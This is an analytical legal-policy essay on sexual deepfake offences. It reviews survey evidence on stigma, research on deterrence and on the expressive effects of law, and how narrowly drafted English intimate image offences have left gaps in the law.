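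A larger survey, Umbach, Henry and colleagues' *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), found that people took real images somewhat more seriously than deepfakes. In mid-2023, 16,693 adults in ten countries rated various acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should). On average, they leaned towards making every act a crime, but they rated sharing real images 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfakes of ordinary people, and secretly filming or photographing someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. The two studies asked different questions, since Kugler and Pace compared harm and blame, and combined making an image with spreading it. But England's harsher treatment of secret photography matches the later survey.

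Only 28% of the people Umbach and colleagues surveyed knew even a little about deepfake pornography, though one-tap apps have since made it far more familiar. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw a digitally generated nude image and judged how much the person shown was harmed and who was to blame. Men saw less harm to victims than women did and held perpetrators less responsible. Americans blamed victims more and perpetrators less than the British and Australians did. A convicted man may therefore lose less standing among men than among women.

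Australia had already made it a crime to create such images, but the ten-country survey gives little support to the idea that this law explains the difference from America. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that nobody should get upset about being deepfaked. Almost everyone disagreed, but average agreement was higher in South Korea, which already had a specific ban (1.8), than in Denmark and Spain, which had no legal protection against such images (1.4).

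### Does the name of an offence change opinions?

*Call it what it is* (2025) reports the most relevant experiments. In the first, 230 people rated six sex crimes and saw "rape" as highly serious, "criminal sexual act" as moderately serious and "gross sexual imposition" as less serious, although the crimes were legally equivalent. In the second, 545 mock jurors read about a trial, and the name of the crime affected how they saw the defendant but not how they saw the victim or whether they convicted. The name of a crime therefore seems able to change how people see a defendant without changing the evidence needed to convict him.

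Mild wording also makes wrongs seem less serious and reduces people's wish to punish them, according to *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025), which reports studies with 3,081 participants in total. Prompting participants to translate the euphemisms into plain language only partly removed the effect. The phrase "purported intimate image" may work like a euphemism on a criminal record.

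The evidence on labels for people is more mixed. *What's in a Name* (Harris and Socia, 2014) found that the phrase "sex offender" increased Americans' support for restrictive policies, compared with a neutral description. In Lowe and Willis's study of 310 people, reported in *New study examines the effect of labels*, those who read labels such as "sex offenders" were less willing to volunteer with the people described. But in *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions*, by Robles, Cheema and colleagues, participants who read an announcement about a fictional offender viewed him negatively whichever label it used.

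One explanation is that labels matter less once readers know what somebody did. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mock jurors knew the facts and the label still affected them.

These experiments suggest that a specific offence could add stigma if its name is plain and clearly sexual, but they give no reason to put AI in the name. None of them compared a harassment conviction with one for making a sexual image, or tested whether mentioning AI makes a crime seem worse.

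### Do labels lose their force as they multiply?

Critics can object that every new label weakens the others. McKnight (2026), a defence solicitor, lists 11 of the main offences that the Crime and Policing Act creates. One is assaulting a shop worker, which was already a crime and has the same six-month maximum sentence as common assault. Parliament has also passed separate offences of copying an intimate picture that the sender meant to disappear and of sharing a semen-stained picture of someone. Few people will ever learn all these names, as Cornford warned of long lists.

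The best reply to the objection that new offence labels weaken existing ones is that people don't know the list of offences. A label that nobody has heard of can't make "murder" or "rape" sound weaker, though it may still be fairly useless.

The danger is greater when many offences share a category. If "sexual offence" covers both rape and saving a disappearing photograph, an employer who sees only the category cannot tell which the offender did, and may assume the worst. Legislators could reduce this problem by creating one offence of intimate image abuse divided into degrees, so that a record would show both the kind of wrong and its seriousness.

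Stigma also depends on offenders being unusual. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.8% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake pornographic video, but 6.2% had watched one of a celebrity. If a legislature followed South Korea and punished deliberate viewing, as many as one adult in 16 could be an offender. People could hardly avoid that many offenders the way they can avoid a colleague who made such images, and they might come to see a conviction as bad luck. This is a good reason to reserve the strongest label for people who make or share the images.

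### When the offender is 15

Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are boys. In South Korea, 83% of those arrested for deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenage boys, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea*. Such a boy might carry a sexual conviction into adulthood for something that took him a few minutes at school. Harris and Socia found that the "juvenile sex offender" label had an especially strong effect on opinion, so youth does not necessarily soften the stigma.

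England's creation offence does little to help a 15-year-old boy who runs a classmate's photograph through a nudification app, because it covers only images that appear to show adults. He instead commits the older offence of making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, which has a ten-year maximum. Under CPS guidance, he need only have made the image deliberately, knowing that it was, or was likely to be, an indecent picture of a child. A 40-year-old man who does the same to an adult colleague faces a maximum of six months under the creation offence.

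Prosecutors can decide not to charge him. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *CPS guidance youth produced sexual imagery* says that prosecutors should not usually prosecute two children of similar age in a relationship who share images consensually. But prosecution may be appropriate where there is exploitation or bullying, and a boy who makes a fake nude of a girl without her consent is much closer to those cases.

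Defenders of a sexual label can reply that the victims are often children too. Just over a third of the people who sought help from South Korea's national support centre in 2024 were girls in their teens or younger. Owen told the Lords that research by Internet Matters, an online safety charity, had found that teenagers considered sexual deepfakes worse than abuse involving real images. If adults called the boy's conduct a prank, they would be telling the girl that they do not take her seriously.

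Some offenders already see their actions as a joke, and the lack of a clear label might confirm that view. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which 3.2% of participants admitted some form of AI-generated image abuse. A clear label would contradict such offenders, whether or not it changed anyone's behaviour.

The law can condemn the act strongly while limiting the stigma on the boy. English youth courts normally prevent the press from naming him, and someone under 18 convicted of making indecent images has to register as a sex offender only if sentenced to at least 12 months in custody. Parliament set the same threshold for under-18s convicted of the new offence of taking intimate photographs. These rules can't stop his school from finding out, but they make it less likely that strangers will learn of the conviction years later.

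The name of the offence on his record is still a problem. Someone who reads that he made an indecent image of a child will probably picture an adult with a sexual interest in children, not a boy who humiliated a girl in his year. A lesser offence for under-18s, defined by the victim's lack of consent, would be fairer to him. It might also describe the girl's complaint better, since she objects to him making a sexual picture of her without asking.

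## Evidence on deterrence and changed norms

People who campaign for a new offence usually hope it will prevent wrongs as well as condemn them. A law against making sexual deepfakes might deter men through fear of punishment, or change what they and the people around them think is acceptable. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on laws unrelated to AI.

### The chance of being caught

Deterrence is the effect that the threat of punishment has on people who might otherwise offend. *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law* (Hermstrüwer and Khesali, 2025) sets out the economist Gary Becker's model, in which an offender compares what he gains if he gets away with a crime and what he loses if he doesn't, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the man in the invented case would pay £100 for his picture and £10,000 to avoid the punishment for making it. If he is neither cautious nor reckless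 about risk, the threat deters him only when he thinks the chance of punishment is above about 1%. If he thinks it is one in a thousand, he would make the picture even if the punishment were five times worse. If he thought it was one in fifty, the original punishment would deter him.

In this model, a harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being punished. Real offenders seem to respond much more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review, which the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises for American policymakers. His later review, *Deterrence*, argues more narrowly that the chance that the police will catch the offender matters most. Tyler (2024) also puts likelihood first, followed by the speed of punishment and then its severity.

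Nagin relies on a handful of careful studies. Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, threatened much longer federal sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records, and a comparison with similar cities found no apparent deterrent effect. Another study found that once young American men were old enough for the adult courts, they rated their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but it found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Under California's "three strikes" law, by contrast, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more for another serious conviction, though the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

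A new offence that duplicates an existing one, without extra police, money or investigative powers, leaves the chance of being caught roughly unchanged. It may raise the maximum sentence, but Nagin thinks lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence and perhaps none. South Korea made this kind of change when it raised its maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes from five years to seven.

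England's creation offence is more promising in one respect, because it introduced a punishment where there had usually been none. Nagin notes that even a short jail term can be a powerful threat. In one experiment, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced imminent imprisonment if they didn't. But those people knew the court could identify them, whereas a man who makes a picture at home and keeps it on his phone runs almost no risk of being caught. The legal scholar Nadler (2017) observes that threatened sanctions deter poorly when the chance of detection is close to zero.

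Cyberflashing is easier to police because the victim sees the picture and can often tell the police who sent it. The offence came into force in England in January 2024, and a court sentenced Nicholas Hawkes for it in March, according to the UK government's *Government cracks down on 'deepfakes' creation* (2024). He had sent images of his genitals to a woman and a 15-year-old girl.

Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into several probabilities, including those of arrest and of conviction after arrest. A specific offence may raise several of these at once if victims recognise it and prosecutors can prove it from a single message.

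The name of the offence may matter too. Nagin thinks someone who is arrested can lose his job and his friends' respect whatever the court later decides, and that these informal consequences may be far worse than the sentence. A man arrested for a sexual offence will have a harder time explaining himself to his family than one arrested for an offensive message. Such consequences are the most plausible way for a label to deter people, but they deter only those who think an arrest is a serious possibility.

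### A one-franc fine

Fear of punishment and respect for the law usually encourage the same behavior, so the effect of a law's message is hard to measure. One solution is to study a law whose penalty is too small to deter anyone. In *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, Funk (2004) studied the Swiss duty to vote. In 1951 five cantons (states) fined people who did not vote, usually one franc, less than a dollar when she wrote. Four of them later abolished the duty.

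Funk compared turnout across the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. She controlled for national trends, lasting differences between cantons, and factors such as age, education and unemployment. Abolishing the duty to vote reduced turnout by about six to ten percentage points on average.

It seems unlikely that so many people had been voting to avoid a one-franc fine. Funk also found that postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls, had no significant effect on turnout. She concluded that the legal duty had influenced people mainly by expressing the norm that they ought to vote. The published version of the study, *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk 2007), has the same main finding.

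The effect varied widely between cantons. In Aargau, where about 80% of voters had been turning out, it was 14 to 18 points, depending on the method. In Zurich, Funk found no effect. Turnout in St. Gallen had already dropped sharply before the change, and when she allowed for a separate trend in each canton, only Aargau still showed a clear and large fall. She warns that this test leaves little variation to study because only four laws changed. Even so, the best real-world evidence that a nearly unenforced law can change behaviour depends heavily on one canton.

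Zurich may have weakened the message by raising its fine for not voting from one franc to ten. Funk suspects that some people then saw the fine as a price and stopped feeling guilty. She could not test this properly because hardly any other canton changed its fine.

Funk's findings apply only loosely to sexual deepfakes. Voting is a public act, and in some small districts an officer collected the fine at the door, so he knew who had failed to vote. Someone who makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague faces no such visit. Funk also studied the repeal of a duty, and the repeal had its largest effect where most people already complied. Her results show that a law can help maintain a habit, which is easier than persuading people to give one up.

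### What people think other people think

According to Cooter's theory, a law can work by changing what people expect of one another, even if their values stay the same. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested something close to this in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). Before the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in June 2015, they gave different versions of an article about the case to more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. People who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

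Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the actual ruling. People again thought others had become more supportive, but this time their own opinions did not change. The pattern held for both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

A ruling can also shift beliefs about public opinion in the opposite direction. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2023), Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the 2022 Dobbs decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. After the ruling, people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by about two percentage points, while their own views mostly stayed the same. The researchers think news coverage of the opposition to Dobbs taught people how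 unpopular it was.

In *Can Dobbs Change Minds on Abortion?*, Fornaro then ran an experiment with 1,536 American adults, some of whom read an excerpt about the ruling before answering questions. The excerpt had no significant effect on their own views or on what they thought others believed. The two studies are compatible if people learn about public opinion from the argument over a law and not from its text. The excerpt was short, was shown two or more years after the ruling, and did not expose readers to any protests.

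Opinions may respond more to laws that people regard as their own. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a study of American states, which found that anti-gay bias fell faster after a state itself legalised same-sex marriage. Inverse reported that bias rose after the Supreme Court's ruling in the 15 states that had not already done so. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the states that legalised early already differed from the others.

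These results offer modest support for a deepfake offence. Most Americans already condemn sexual deepfakes, so a ban would match public opinion, and news of it might show someone who disapproves of them that her colleagues agree. But nobody in these studies had to object to anything. An offence in a British statute mostly about data will also never get as much attention as a landmark Supreme Court case, and the campaign for the offence probably reached more people than the statute did.

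### Which side of the line

In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) separated the effect of a law from the opinions that produced it by studying laws that draw a line at an arbitrary point, such as the minimum age for buying alcohol. Selling beer to someone a month short of 18 is hardly more harmful than selling it to someone a month past 18. If people judge the two sales very differently, the law is the most likely reason.

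Participants read short stories about someone's behaviour and rated how socially appropriate it was. In one story, a shopkeeper sold alcohol to a young man known as a local vandal, whose age varied by a few months between versions. Each participant saw only one version. The other stories concerned sex with someone near the age of consent, undeclared cash at customs, drink-driving and speeding. In one method, participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report what people in general think.

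The experiments, with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, showed that laws can change social norms. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021), an earlier version, gives more detail on the British experiments. Ratings dropped sharply at the legal line for sex with minors, alcohol sales and undeclared cash, but the effects were weak or absent for drink-driving and speeding. Thresholds with no legal significance produced no such drop, so people were not merely reacting to a number.

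Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, repeated the method with about 4,000 people in Florida and Texas and again found generally strong effects. They tested whether the law stigmatises people differently by race or gender, and found a significant difference in only one of 12 stories, where illegal gun ownership attracted more stigma if the owner was black. The team included all the original researchers, so the study is a less independent check than one by other researchers would be.

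Lane and colleagues suggest that the law has more effect when people think that lawbreakers act deliberately and that the police can detect them. People who make sexual deepfakes do act deliberately, but they are hard for the police to detect.

This is the best evidence that a law can change norms, but it concerns conduct that goes from lawful to unlawful. England made that change in February 2026 for people who make such a picture and show it to nobody. A state that gives a new name to something already criminal does not make that change, and these experiments provide no evidence that the second prohibition would lower anyone's opinion of the conduct further.

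The characters in the stories also knew the law, so the shopkeeper could check his customer's age against it. A 15-year-old with a nudification app may never have wondered whether using it is a crime, and if he doesn't know about the prohibition, he can't learn from it that the act is wrong.

In a laboratory experiment by Hermstrüwer and Khesali, pairs of participants competed at a task, and the winner could take some of the loser's money. Winners faced no punishment for taking it, and they took slightly more than half on average. Some groups first voted on whether taking the money was socially acceptable. Voting reduced theft compared with no vote only when the researchers announced the result.

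An older experiment by Tyran and Feld also suggests that shared expectations affect compliance. Severe penalties almost eliminated free-riding in a game where players contributed to a common fund, but people also obeyed a rule with mild penalties if the group had accepted it in a referendum. The vote led them to expect that others would cooperate.

Unlicensed file-sharing may be a closer comparison to deepfakes, because people also do it alone, at home and in seconds. Hermstrüwer and Khesali cite research in which Silicon Valley engineers said their own moral principles kept them from breaking trade-secret law, and note that this effect did not extend to sharing files online.

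### Texting at the wheel

Bans on texting while driving are a useful comparison because general law already covered much of the danger. Before the bans, a driver who drifted into the next lane while typing could be charged with careless or reckless driving. The bans also apply to drivers who text without swerving. American states adopted the bans at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them.

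The economists Rahi Abouk and Scott Adams studied road deaths from 2007 to 2010, focusing on crashes involving one vehicle and one person, which they thought were the most likely to result from distraction. Conversable Economist's *Does banning texts while driving work* (2013) quotes their finding that fatal accidents fell strongly in the month after a texting ban and returned towards normal within about three months. Adams thought drivers had reacted to the announcement and then gone back to their old habits, according to UWM (2013), his university's news service.

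Even the temporary fall depended on enforcement. It appeared where the ban covered all drivers and texting was a "primary" offence, meaning police could stop a driver for texting alone. Where texting was a "secondary" offence, and police needed another reason to stop the car, the ban had at best no effect. Both kinds of ban carry much the same message, but drivers have little to fear from the secondary kind.

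Later research is somewhat more encouraging. Reagan (2021), in *Review of recent literature on the effectiveness of distracted driving laws*, reviewed 16 studies and averaged the results of the five national ones with adequate methods and comparable measures. Fatal crashes and deaths were about 6% lower after any statewide ban and about 12% lower after a primary ban on handheld phones. Reagan considered one study's results too large to believe, and excluding it lowers the averages to roughly 3% and 8%. Reagan warned that none of the five compared drivers affected by a ban with unaffected drivers in the same state, so they cannot show that the bans caused the reductions.

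Broad bans on phone use while driving seem to work better than narrow ones. *New Study Finds Hands-free Cellphone Laws Associated with Fewer Driver Deaths* (Nationwide Children's Hospital, 2021) reports a study that favoured laws against handling a phone at all. The hospital suggests that such laws may send a clearer message and that drivers may find it easier to believe the police could enforce them. According to Automotive Fleet, rear-end crashes fell substantially in Oregon and Washington, which banned holding a phone even at a temporary stop, but California did not achieve the same gains.

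*Short-term impacts of all-driver handheld cellphone bans* is especially relevant to AI-specific laws. It studies Georgia and Illinois, which had already banned texting for all drivers and phone use for teenage drivers when they banned handheld phones for all drivers. The new laws placed no further restrictions on teenagers, but texting while driving among them fell by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points more than in comparison states.

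This duplicate prohibition appears to have changed behaviour. Publicity may have reminded teenagers of the rule, or they may have copied adults who put their phones away. But the new law also made enforcement easier, because an officer who saw a driver holding a phone no longer had to work out the driver's age or what he was doing with it. Teenagers who noticed this had good reason to think they were more likely to be caught.

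Arizona shows how such gains can fade. After its ban on holding a phone, drivers spent 26% less time on handheld calls but scrolled about as much as before, according to *Arizona's 'no holding' law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025), from the American road safety institute IIHS. The full study, *Evaluation of Arizona's statewide handheld cellphone ban*, found that both kinds of phone use had increased by 2024. State troopers had written fewer tickets every year since 2021. In Colorado, by contrast, citations for using a device at the wheel rose 216% under a new ban, and the state recorded nearly 9% fewer crashes involving inattentive drivers in 2025, according to Denver7's *Colorado's ban on hand-held cellphone use* (2026). One year's decline in one state could be chance, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

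If deepfake laws work like bans on texting while driving, announcing a new offence might reduce the making of such images for a few months, and only steady enforcement would extend the effect. The comparison is also a reason not to limit the offence to AI. Under a ban on texting alone, the police have to establish exactly what the driver was doing with the phone, and under an offence limited to AI-generated pictures they would have to establish how the picture was made. An offence of making or sharing any sexual image without consent would avoid that problem, as a ban on holding a phone while driving does.

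### What followed the deepfake laws

The British government announced an offence of creating sexual deepfakes on 16 April 2024. The minister Laura Farris said it "sends a crystal clear message that making this material is immoral". McGlynn and Toparlak reported that two operators blocked British visitors after the announcement.

The offence that Farris announced never became law. It was an amendment to a criminal justice bill that fell when Parliament dissolved for the July 2024 election. The operators therefore reacted to a law they expected, much as American drivers seem to have reacted to news of a texting ban.

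Other pressures could have contributed. Sharing sexual deepfakes had been a crime in England since January, and the Online Safety Act was giving the regulator Ofcom new powers over websites. The announcement might have been the last of several reasons for an operator who already saw Britain as a growing legal risk. A technology-neutral offence of making sexual images without consent would have threatened these businesses just as much. A promise to enforce harassment law more strictly probably would not have, because customers' ordinary use of the site was not a crime under that law.

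Blocking visitors is also a poor measure of how many images people make, because people in the UK can hide their location with a VPN or use another app. One of the two sites, the largest for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025, days after Congress passed the Take It Down Act. The closure is weak evidence that a specific law worked, since the site attributed it to the loss of a service provider. Even if the law made the provider nervous, that would be commercial caution, with no sign that anybody's view of deepfakes had changed.

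In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's general law against unfair competition, citing breaches of laws on intimate images and child abuse material to show that the business was unlawful. Within a year, his office said, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Because the suit relied on both general and more specific laws, the result does not favor either side of the dispute.

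South Korea's experience is a reason not to expect too much from specific offences. Making sexual deepfakes for distribution was already a crime there, yet the country had a wave of cases in 2024, and most of those arrested were teenage boys. The law may have prevented some cases, but its message had plainly not reached many schools.

Arrest figures since the tougher 2024 law can't show whether it worked. An increase could mean that more people committed the crime, that more victims came forward, or that the police were trying harder. The reform also made it a crime to possess or watch such images, so the figures now include people whose conduct was previously lawful. A broader general offence could have had the same effect on the count, unlike the old law against distributing obscene material, which did not cover private making.

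Umbach and colleagues found in their ten-country survey that people in countries with specific laws still admitted making or sharing deepfake pornography, and they took this as a sign that the laws were not deterring enough people. The finding counts against the expectation that a law would end the practice. It is weaker evidence on whether the laws helped, since burglary also persists in countries that prohibit it. The survey took place only once, so it could not show whether behaviour changed after a law passed, and countries that legislated early may have done so because they had a worse problem.

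The Grok scandal is similarly ambiguous evidence. When users generated the sexualised images, sharing such images had been a crime in England for about two years, and Parliament had passed an offence of creating them but not yet brought it into force. Neither law stopped these users. But many of them were probably abroad, and the product made generating the images so easy that even a well-known law might not have deterred people.

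A better evaluation could use the method of the texting studies, because American states also adopted their deepfake laws at different times. Researchers could survey people in each state before and after a law changed, asking whether they had made or shared such an image and whether they thought doing so was a crime. Answers to the second question would show whether people knew about the law. If men stopped making the images without knowing about it, something else must have stopped them, such as app stores removing the tools.

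The deterrent effect of deepfake laws is hard to measure. Officials record a fatal crash whether or not anybody complains, but many victims of deepfakes never learn that the image exists, so surveys of victims would miss them. Offenders may be less willing to admit what they did once it is a crime, which would make any law look effective. Police figures could make a law look ineffective, because recorded crime can rise even while the number of images falls if a new offence persuades more women to report what happened to them.

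## How specific offences open and close gaps

A new offence that deters nobody can still do harm, even though it appears only to add to what the law already forbids. It can leave a gap, meaning conduct that is just as wrong as what it covers but that no offence prohibits. It can also make older law harder to use. The expressive case for AI-specific prohibitions has to outweigh these harms.

### Where gaps come from

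The simplest cause of a gap is a definition tied to one technique. A ban on AI-generated nudes does not cover the same picture made by hand, so it leaves a gap unless some other offence covers that picture.

Naming a technique in an offence also gives prosecutors something extra to prove. Many image editors now include AI features, so a man who made a fake nude might have let the software match the skin tone and done everything else by hand. A court would have to decide whether that counted as using AI.

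Terms like this can lead courts to odd conclusions. Robinson and Cahill's *The Accelerating Degradation of American Criminal Codes* (2005) describes an Illinois defendant who complained that two offences punished the same conduct very differently. The court replied that the offences were not identical, because one required a "dangerous weapon" and the other a "deadly weapon", a term that state law did not define.

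A specific offence can also suggest that whatever it leaves out is allowed. Robinson and Cahill explain that courts try to read statutes so that none is redundant. If general fraud law already covers voice cloning, an offence of AI voice fraud adds nothing, so a defence lawyer can argue that the general law must be narrower than it appeared. This is unlikely to work against the Fraud Act 2006, which plainly covers lying for money by any method. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *General Versus Specific Statutes*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, defendants often argue that a later specific statute has repealed a general one, and courts often reject the argument. Such arguments have a better chance where the reach of the older law was already doubtful, such as whether harassment law covers a single fake picture.

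The remaining cause is displacement, which happens when prosecutors charge a specific offence in place of a general one that carries a heavier sentence. Robinson, Kussmaul and Sarahne (2021), in *How Criminal Code Drafting Form Can Restrain Prosecutorial and Legislative Excesses*, give two examples from Pennsylvania. Someone who steals a $3,000 book from a private owner faces up to seven years in prison, but the specific offence of library theft has a maximum of one year. Drugging someone to rape them carries up to seven years under its own section, while attempted rape, which covers the same act, carries up to 20.

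England has a similar mismatch for sexual deepfakes. If a man sends fake nudes of his former girlfriend to her employer week after week until she is afraid to go to work, he may be guilty of the most serious stalking offence, which has a maximum sentence of ten years. Sharing an intimate image has a maximum of two years. A prosecutor who charged only the sharing offence, because its name fits the pictures, would give up most of the available sentence and leave the stalking off the record.

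### Choosing between an old law and a new one

Whether a specific offence displaces the older law depends partly on whether prosecutors can still use that law. English and American courts have disagreed on this, though they were deciding slightly different questions.

The leading English case is R v Rimmington (2005). LawTeacher's *R v Rimmington* (2019), a summary for students, reports that Anthony Rimmington posted 538 packages of crude and racist material to individuals. Prosecutors charged him with public nuisance, an offence that judges had developed over centuries and that had no fixed maximum sentence. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed his conviction because wronging many people one at a time does not amount to harming the public. The judges added that where a statute covers the conduct, prosecutors should charge the statutory offence unless they have a good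 reason not to. LawTeacher's *R v Rimmington and R v Goldstein* notes that avoiding a statute's time limit would not normally be a good enough reason.

In Rimmington, the judges were protecting Parliament's statutes against offences made by judges. The laws on fraud, harassment and malicious communications are all statutes, so the rule does not stop a prosecutor from choosing one of them over a newer offence. If the rule also covered choices between statutes, displacement would be close to automatic. Rimmington concerned the old offence of public nuisance, which Parliament abolished in 2022 and replaced with a statutory one, as the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026) explains.

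The American case, *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), involved two overlapping bans on convicted felons receiving guns, both passed by Congress in 1968. One had a maximum sentence of five years and the other a maximum of two. A trial judge gave Batchelder five years under the harsher ban. An appeals court held that he could get no more than two, partly because it considered the milder ban Congress's most recent decision on the penalty. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the longer sentence. It held that when an act violates two statutes, the government may prosecute under either, as long as it does not discriminate against any class of defendants.

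Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that if the milder ban had displaced the harsher one, a felon who obtained a single bullet would have faced five years and a felon who obtained a gun would have faced two, because only the harsher ban covered ammunition. Congress had passed the milder ban as a last-minute amendment, without hearings. Its sponsor, Senator Long, had said it would "take nothing from" the other one, which helped persuade the court that Congress meant both to stand. Legislators who add an AI offence can keep existing law in force more reliably by saying so in the statute, as the EU did with its ban.

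Neither decision settles what prosecutors will do. In the best-known deepfake cases, such as those against James Strahler in Ohio and William Yeates in Australia, they charged the new offence alongside older ones, so it did not displace them. Those cases attracted a lot of publicity, and displacement is more likely in a small case that ends with a guilty plea to one charge. In England, the code for prosecutors tells them to choose charges that reflect the seriousness of the offending and give the court adequate sentencing powers, which should prevent the worst cases of displacement if they have time to follow it.

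### English intimate image law, one gap at a time

In English intimate image law, specific offences have often left gaps, and Parliament has repeatedly had to create new offences to fill them.

The 2003 offence of voyeurism covered secretly recording someone during a private act, such as undressing, in a place where they could expect privacy. The offender also had to intend someone to look at the image for sexual gratification. A man who photographed up a woman's skirt on a train did not commit this offence, since she was in public and doing nothing private. Parliament had probably not thought about this case, because camera phones were still new. Prosecutors sometimes charged people like him with outraging public decency, another offence made by judges.

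The 2015 offence of disclosing private sexual images to cause distress left two gaps. Legislators had vengeful former partners in mind, so the offence did not cover people who shared such images for money or as a joke. Legislators also deliberately excluded altered images.

The upskirting offence followed in 2019, and its specific wording clearly left a gap. Parliament defined it as recording the genitals or buttocks beneath someone's clothing, which left out "downblousing", photographing down a woman's top. In 2022 Parliament added an offence of recording someone who is breastfeeding. For a time, a man who photographed a woman's breast in a park for sexual gratification therefore committed a crime if she was breastfeeding, but not if she was leaning forward to tie her shoe.

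The Law Commission reviewed these laws in its 2022 report on intimate image abuse. It found gaps in the motives, the kinds of image and the kinds of sharing that the offences covered. It also found that victims' rights depended on which offence prosecutors had charged. For example, victims of voyeurism and upskirting had lifelong anonymity, but victims of the 2015 disclosure offence did not, even though police had recorded at least 28,201 reports of that offence by the end of 2021.

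The Commission proposed replacing most of the patchwork with one scheme that uses a single definition of an intimate image, based on what the picture shows. Taking or sharing such an image without consent would be a basic offence with a maximum sentence of six months, whatever the motive. More serious offences, with maximum sentences of two or three years, would cover people who acted for sexual gratification, meant to humiliate the victim or threatened to share an image. More than 300 of the 354 respondents supported an offence without a motive requirement.

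The scheme would have covered downblousing, jokes and the sharing of altered pictures together. It left out making a deepfake because the Commission thought this was not harmful enough to be a crime. A unified law can therefore have a gap too, but the Commission had considered this one and given reasons for it.

Parliament accepted the scheme but enacted it in stages. The Online Safety Act 2023 created the offences of sharing and threatening to share intimate images, including altered ones, but not the offence of taking them. From January 2024 a man could commit a crime by sharing a downblousing photograph that he had taken lawfully. The gap came from this partial enactment rather than from narrow drafting, since a good definition was already on the statute book.

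The offence of creating a purported intimate image has no motive requirement, but in July 2026 the offences of taking a real one still did, because ministers had not yet brought the new taking offence into force. At that point it was a crime to make a fake nude of a colleague as a joke, but not to photograph down her top as a joke. Time limits for prosecution also differed. Prosecutors normally have six months to begin a case for a minor offence. Parliament gave them longer for making or requesting a fake, but not at first for the basic offence of sharing an intimate image. Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the longer limit to sharing.

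That Act closes two further gaps. The offence of supplying generators applies to the companies behind the apps, which earlier intimate image offences did not cover. That gap was the result of slow legislation, since one nudification website was already receiving millions of visits in 2021. The new offence of taking intimate images will apply whatever the motive, and will replace the recording parts of the voyeurism and upskirting offences.

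But the same schedule also creates the very narrow offences of copying a disappearing picture and of sharing a "semen-defaced image". The offences about nudity did not cover semen-defaced photographs because such a photograph may show a fully clothed woman. The sharing offence applies to an image "made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way", but it defines the image's content much more narrowly. A man who shares a picture of a colleague that he has defaced with urine does not commit the offence, nor does a man who makes a semen-defaced picture and keeps it. Parliament could have covered the urine by defining the wrong as sexually degrading someone's image.

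Of these gaps, the ones that affected deepfakes came from an express exclusion, a considered decision about making images, and a delay in dealing with suppliers. None of the gaps arose because a statute failed to mention AI.

### Leaving out the technology

Technology-neutral drafting means defining a wrong by its effect or by the act, without naming the technology. The usual argument for it is that technology changes faster than statutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further, arguing that legislators should usually not respond to new technology at all. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then regulate it, as happened with the printing press, magazines and elevators. He argues that the resulting laws are hard to update and tend to favour established companies, which are best placed to influence them. "Fraud is still fraud,"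 he writes, and he thinks general law on matters such as injuries, contracts and crime can deal with AI.

That argument is persuasive about fraud but less useful for the making of sexual deepfakes, which no general English offence covered. Dickinson allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general". An offence of making realistic sexual images of someone without consent, whatever the method, would seem to qualify. His argument counts more against naming AI in the offence than against creating the offence.

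The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued in 2006 that technological neutrality is a sensible starting point, but that legislators may have to be specific to give people legal certainty. A year later, the British law professor Chris Reed pointed out that people use the term for several different aims, and that a rule meant to fit every technology can be too abstract for anyone to apply with confidence.

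American computer crime law shows that an offence can be unclear when it names no technique. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer, and for 35 years people were unsure what that covered. Prosecutors used the law against a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2021, partly because the government's reading could have made criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

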